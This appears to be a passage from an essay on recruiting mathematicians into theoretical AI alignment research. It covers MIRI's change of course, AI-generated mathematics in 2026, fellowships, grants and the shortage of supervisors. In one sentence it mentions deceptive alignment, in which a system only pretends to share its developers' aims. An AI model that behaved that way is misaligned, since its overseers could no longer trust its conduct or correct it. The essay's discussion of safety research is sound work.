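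Dewey's 10% estimate assumes a mature theory, so the chance that one more mathematician would help significantly must be lower. If, hypothetically, ten more theorists raised the chance of a mature theory in time by five percentage points, they would raise the chance of significant help by half a point. That might still be worth the money to reduce the risk of extinction. Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and he understood that it could have expanded with more money, which suggests that people were not the scarce input.

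The estimate doesn't carry over directly to Kosoy's agenda, because she thinks MIRI neglected the mathematics she builds on. But one of Dewey's reasons has held up. He thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would resemble the machine learning of the time.

### Manheim's defence

In 2023, David Manheim defended mathematical work on AI safety, with suggestions from Kosoy. He pointed out that many experimental projects investigate problems that theorists had identified years earlier, so a theory can be useful to people who never apply its theorems. He also thought it premature to give up for lack of time, because short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. And if policy and human oversight can keep the first human-level systems in check for a decade or two, people will still need something better for the far more capable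 systems that follow.

His best argument is that one more mathematician choosing theory took little away from experiments. Research on the safety of language models was no longer badly short of money, and the people likely to contribute to the mathematics were not all equally suited to deep learning. This was a strong argument in 2023, but coding agents have since made it much easier for mathematicians to run experiments, so choosing theory probably takes more away from experiments now.

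Manheim added that mathematical safety work is among the least likely to make AI more capable. One reader was less sure and had kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building better planners.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares had written that the newer programme had largely failed. The organisation changed its aims in 2023, and MIRI (2024) explained that policy and communications would probably now take priority over research. Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

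MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. Its leaders had lost hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than they expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers expected artificial general intelligence within ten years, with a median estimate of nine. MIRI then broke with its agent foundations team in 2024. One person at MIRI disagreed with the general change, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength and that it could use its experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

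At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Kosoy would also predict slow progress in a field with too few people, so it can't settle the argument about recruitment. Soares and Yudkowsky hold the more radical view that humanity should not attempt alignment at all until it has found a way to make people smarter. On that view, even very able recruits would not be enough.

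In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Kosoy wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people drew too strong a conclusion, that every approach of this kind was doomed. She thinks MIRI made real progress but could have done much more. She described it as badly organised and something of an echo chamber, and said it paid too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She had not felt comfortable saying this while MIRI was paying her. She also considers MIRI's extreme pessimism overconfident, since people who understand AI so poorly should be uncertain about how soon it will become dangerous.

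She is right that the failure of one small organisation is weak evidence of what other theorists could do with other methods. But the argument about time does not depend on MIRI's competence, and it has become stronger since 2023, when Kosoy still expected several decades. Irving's best guess is that superintelligence will arrive within two to three years, though he hopes it takes ten or twenty.

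A long pause in AI development would remove the shortage of time. A reader asked MIRI why it would campaign for a pause without supporting the research that the pause was meant to allow. Someone speaking for MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. So the shortage of time was probably not the leaders' only doubt about agent foundations.

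### What AI systems can prove

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so if each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

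Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). Progress had also been quick earlier in the year. An AI system disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In March, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) noted that the best score on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark had risen from about 10% to 37.5% in a few months. The benchmark's hardest problems might take a mathematician a week.

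### Cheap proofs and the value of a mathematician

If proofs were automated and took no time, a theorist who now spends one day a week choosing definitions and four days proving things about them could do five times as much, while a colleague who only proves theorems would add nothing. The strong problem-solvers Kosoy had room for in her agenda would lose the most value. But her fellows would also have had to make existing ideas more precise, which is harder to automate.

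Africa draws the opposite conclusion about a different group, arguing that the return on funding "the right mathematicians" would rise a lot. He expects AI to take over nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months of his essay, with mathematics perhaps somewhat behind programming. But he expects it to make people only about twice as fast at formalisation, which means turning vague concerns into precise questions, with no larger jump for eighteen months. One example of formalisation is defining deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims, precisely enough that a test for it would test the right thing. Three of the five agendas he considered had not found the right precise questions. He admits that the quantitative evidence about formalisation is thin, and he knew of no good benchmark for it.

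When proofs are easy to produce, ordinary problem-solvers become less valuable and people with good judgement become more valuable. This is a reason to recruit fewer people and choose them more carefully, which brings Kosoy's position closer to Wentworth's.

Whether automation favours alignment is a separate question. When a reader asked Manheim in 2023 if language models might speed up theoretical safety work, he answered that they would probably help capabilities research at least as much, making them a net loss. A January 2025 essay was more hopeful, describing theoretical alignment as getting a "second chance". Resolution has since based its plans on the claim that "theory unlocks higher automation".

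The argument is that AI systems can produce far more research than people can read, and that much of it will only look like progress. Experiments can filter out some of the bad work. Theory provides another filter, because a proof either works or does not, and AI systems are best at tasks where somebody can check the answer. Among other theorems, Resolution wants an asymptotic guarantee that, with enough data and training time, a given training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level. Such theorems exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution's researchers would have to make assumptions about how training goes.

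People would choose those assumptions and the definitions. Irving still wants very strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists for this, and he looks for "definitional creativity" in them. He hopes the mathematics will be fairly shallow. For instance, a good model of an AI system as a large collection of fast heuristics might take six months or a year to develop. He thinks the prospects would be very poor if alignment needed decades of deep theory.

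If the definitions are wrong, the filter fails. Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will concern toy models and need accompanying experiments, and it is not confident that automation will work in time. Manheim's worry also remains, since companies can measure capabilities directly and use the same AI systems to improve them. Somebody still has to tell automated researchers what to work on, though, and a mathematically minded reviewer of Kosoy's agenda suggested that they might be given the problems she has described. Access to the models could be difficult. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that researchers objected to the model being closed, and Resolution expects that outsiders may need strong security before a company lets them use its best models.

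Human judgement may not stay especially valuable for long either. People acquire it through years of research and close mentorship, and according to Resolution, there is no reason machines could not acquire it too. Irving expects machines to lag in such skills, but not by the years that many people assume. If he is right, a mathematician who already has good judgement could be very useful to alignment now, while a student who needs five years to develop it might finish too late.

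## Recruitment programmes, money and supervision

By the summer of 2026, many mathematicians were wondering what else they could do. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by an academic mathematician that was online by 27 July, describes this among the author's colleagues. Amateurs were getting GPT to prove career-defining theorems, and some colleagues feared that their life's work no longer mattered. A year earlier, they had stared in disbelief when the author tried to explain that AI might cause human extinction. They still stared, but now they also asked what they should do, and the author had no good answer.

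### The supply in 2026

AI companies can offer these people a job. According to the author, top mathematicians who had run research groups for decades were going to OpenAI "without even having considered x-risk for five minutes" (x-risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The author mainly wanted to talk them out of joining, and considered recruiting any of them to alignment a "stretch goal". Private conversations had worked fairly well. About 20 people the author knew personally had come to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 5%. But those conversations depended on existing trust, and the author expected the next 200 people, mostly distant acquaintances, to be harder to persuade.

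One commenter worried more generally that, because the people who foresaw the danger entered the field first, those who arrive later will on average have thought less about what would help, and some may make things worse. If so, fewer mathematicians will contribute to alignment than move into AI.

For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 younger mathematicians between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered the question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said their chance of doing so had fallen in the last couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected more difficulty getting an academic post.

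The survey's respondents had just had a shock. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids (Gamburd 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*). Some ten thousand software agents had produced it in 88 hours. Almost everyone answered the survey before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, so the mood may have worsened since.

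Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an informal temperature check. They distributed it through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. None of the multiple-choice questions asked where people would go if they left. In the written answers, one respondent was considering AI safety, but only if they became "sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and believed they could make a difference. Another planned to carry on with mathematics until forced out, and a third wondered about studying something more applied. The survey is decent evidence that many young mathematicians might leave, but very weak evidence of how many would choose alignment.

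The most famous person to make the move is Tsimerman, who announced his job at OpenAI minutes after receiving the Fields Medal in July 2026 (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). The forum post's concern about carelessness does not apply to him. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* notes that he had co-written a paper the year before on futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity. He thought the best place to work on the problem was inside a company that builds AI systems.

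Tsimerman hopes to do work there that is close to what theorists want. He said in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), published on the day of the award, that mathematicians could help to understand how systems of AI agents behave and to prove that they will not act in unintended ways. He also expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and he had stopped taking graduate students. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) describes his move as a leave of absence from the University of Toronto. At least one mathematician of the highest rank was therefore willing to switch, but he did not join any of the independent theory groups.

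Other mathematicians oppose working with the companies. After OpenAI's model Astra settled a well-known open problem in group theory, tasmin wrote *Mathematicians need to act*, urging colleagues not to collaborate with AI companies for the foreseeable future. Someone who took this advice could still join a non-profit such as Resolution, though Resolution relies on the companies' models for much of its research.

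### Courses and fellowships

A mathematician who wants to learn about alignment can now find a course fairly easily. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs the conference whose physicists impressed Wentworth. More than 100 people attended the August 2025 edition in Berkeley, where, according to Iliad, participants could propose and lead their own sessions. The conference is a good way to meet people in the field, but a complete beginner would probably need some teaching first.

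Iliad began to provide that in April 2026 with the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in London. Iliad planned 20 modules, one for each working day, with around six and a half hours of learning a day. The course covers topics including learning theory, the theory of reinforcement learning, interpretability, agent foundations and debate. Students typically have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and each receives $5,000 towards travel and housing. Those who do very well may go on to the Iliad Fellowship to do individual research under a mentor.

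Both programmes grew out of a six-week residency that Iliad ran with PIBBSS, which also ran the summer fellowship Kosoy was recruiting for. According to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, mathematicians and physicists worked with established mentors on a research proposal and received between $6,000 and $15,000, depending on seniority. Splitting the residency in two makes sense, because teaching is much easier to expand than mentoring. As Udell announced, Iliad has released its course materials, including exercises with solutions, so people can study them without taking up a place.

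A cheaper course prepares people to work on Kosoy's agenda in particular. Gergely and Kōshin designed it for the Monastic Academy and ALTER, a research organisation on whose board Kosoy has served, and planned to start in March 2025. Gergely, the lecturer, has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked with Kosoy for two years. The course took four hours a week for six weeks. Applicants sent in solutions to two entry problems and needed the mathematical skill of someone finishing a mathematics degree, but little specialised knowledge. Participants paid $200, and the British research funder ARIA covered full refunds for those who attended every week and completed the course.

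The organisers started with a set of questions that they wanted participants to be able to solve. They realised that teaching everything the questions required would take quite a long course, so they offered the first part, 24 hours long, as a trial. That is enough to introduce a good student to learning theory, but Kosoy wanted people who had already proved original theorems. For her stream at MATS in 2024, the ideal candidate could also take a vague description of a problem and make it rigorous. Neither course is long enough to teach that to someone who has never done research.

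Two larger programmes go straight to supervised research. PIBBSS pairs about 20 fellows, mostly from fields that study complex systems, with AI safety mentors for three months. MATS lasts 12 weeks and provides a $15,000 stipend plus $12,000 for computing. In summer 2026 it had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, but much of its research is experimental or about policy.

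MATS has trained more than 450 researchers and reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. But MATS selects people who want such a career, and many of them would presumably have entered the field anyway. PIBBSS counts 73 alumni placed in government, AI safety labs and universities, some of whom could be scientists who returned to academic work. Neither programme's figures separate mathematicians from other alumni. It is too early to judge the Intensive by what its students do next.

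There is some evidence that good applicants outnumber places. Writing for Iliad, self embedded agent announced three additional Fellowship cohorts, due to start before the end of 2026, and gave the number and quality of applicants as a reason. Organisers are not neutral judges of their own applicants, but they have to find mentors for the people they admit, which gives them a reason to reject weak ones.

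### Grants and salaries

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. The project's total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Even if AISI spent all of it on this round, the average grant would be £450,000.

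Most applicants therefore failed at the first stage, where AISI judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. This suggests that many proposals were a poor fit and would not have been funded even if AISI had had more money, though a funder with twice the budget might have drawn up a longer shortlist.

We also don't know how many of the 60 projects are mathematical. AISI mentions mathematics and learning theory alongside economics and cognitive science, but doesn't say how many projects belong to each. At least two of the three projects it describes in detail brought senior theorists from other subjects into alignment. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying incentives and information in AI systems, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability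 distribution. The third project is an AI system designed to reason transparently.

Work like Kosoy's is also eligible. AISI invites research on how to find a prior that an efficient algorithm can use, a problem taken partly from her agenda. Her group, CORAL, has also received one of the 15 grants of up to £500,000 each listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

CORAL still raised nothing when Kosoy asked donors on the funding site Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year, in addition to herself and Alex Appel. The request is undated but was online by 17 March 2026. CORAL had spent about $400,000 from ARIA, MIRI and several other sources in the previous year.

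This suggests that money was the immediate limit, at least at CORAL. About two months earlier, Kosoy had written that her agenda lacked researchers, but CORAL might not have been able to pay a suitable mathematician who turned up that spring. However, Manifund is only one source of funding, and donors may have doubted the agenda or hesitated to fund a person who hadn't been chosen yet. Money alone might not have been enough, because the first risk Kosoy listed was failing to find a suitable researcher, and the second was hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

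Elsewhere, money has become abundant. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 400 times what CORAL spent in a year. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after first speaking with Resolution. At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise an initial $100–150 million and to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright and made the other $52 million, almost a third of the grant, conditional on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. The condition suggests that Coefficient Giving may not have expected Resolution to fill its posts easily, though uncertainty about computing costs could also explain part of it. Resolution wrote at its launch that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one of the things preventing funders from spending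 their money. It admitted that it might make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people.

Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding research elsewhere, which could in principle help a group like CORAL. Resolution also expects far more philanthropic money to come through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic's flotation. Even if it does, a small theory group may get none of it, because funders find it easier to make one large grant than to assess many small projects. Resolution said it became a big organisation partly because of the advantages of being a single large target for funding.

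### Supervisors

Even Tsimerman once needed someone to give him problems. As a graduate student at Princeton, he spent eight months reading and grew more anxious, until he begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for something concrete. Sarnak chose a problem from an area Tsimerman disliked, and they wrote up the solution together. Sarnak then gave him harder problems. When Tsimerman returned after a few months without progress, Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another, because he wanted his student to learn what makes hard problems hard. According to Quanta Magazine, Tsimerman set out to prove that he could choose his own research agenda only after his doctorate.

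A newcomer to alignment can get problems from Levine's list, but they need somebody who knows the subject to tell them which of their failures were instructive, and such people have little time. Kosoy's 2024 MATS stream offered one hour-long group video call a week, answers to written questions usually within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts. This might suit a postdoc who already knows how to do research, but a student in Tsimerman's position would probably need more.

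Resolution has the money to supervise newcomers but has mostly chosen not to. At its launch, it said it did not currently plan to recruit or develop people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentorship. It recognised that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and it wanted the field to create something like postdoctoral positions for those with ideas of their own. A few such positions exist, including at PIBBSS, which supports established researchers for six to twelve months at $6,000 to $10,000 a month.

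Experienced applicants may also have trouble getting in. A mathematician leaving a postdoc in mathematical physics for AI safety wrote in the forum post's discussion that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications. The team reportedly had too many, and the people responsible for hiring were busy with less developed parts of the organisation.

This is one person's report. Resolution's announcement of the grant does not mention a closed team, and it invites theorists who want to move quickly to apply for research scientist positions. Both accounts could be true, since one team can be full while the organisation is hiring, or the team may have reopened once the money arrived. If the report is right, there were plenty of mathematicians in the area closest to their training but little time to assess them. But we cannot tell from the large number of applications how many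 of the applicants were good enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each supervisor takes on three newcomers for two years, and that one of the three can then supervise others. Ten supervisors would become 20 after two years and 40 after four. Irving's best guess is that superintelligence is two to three years away, which leaves time for only one doubling. Recruiting ten mathematicians who have already led research groups, and who need six months to learn the subject, would add ten supervisors in six months instead of two years.

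Daniel Murfet, for example, gave up a tenured position in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, and then helped to found Resolution. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry to study how neural networks learn, so Murfet could use much of his existing expertise. A leading expert in a more distant branch of mathematics might need much longer before they could advise anyone. Still, according to the forum post, the people leaving for OpenAI include some who have run research groups for decades. If a few of them could do what Murfet did, they would relieve the shortage of supervisors.

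Agent foundations has fewer such people to draw on. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, names five members, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, and says they will continue in the spirit of MIRI's former team. Gillen thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and generally considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. The team will hire more experienced researchers first, then interns and junior researchers.
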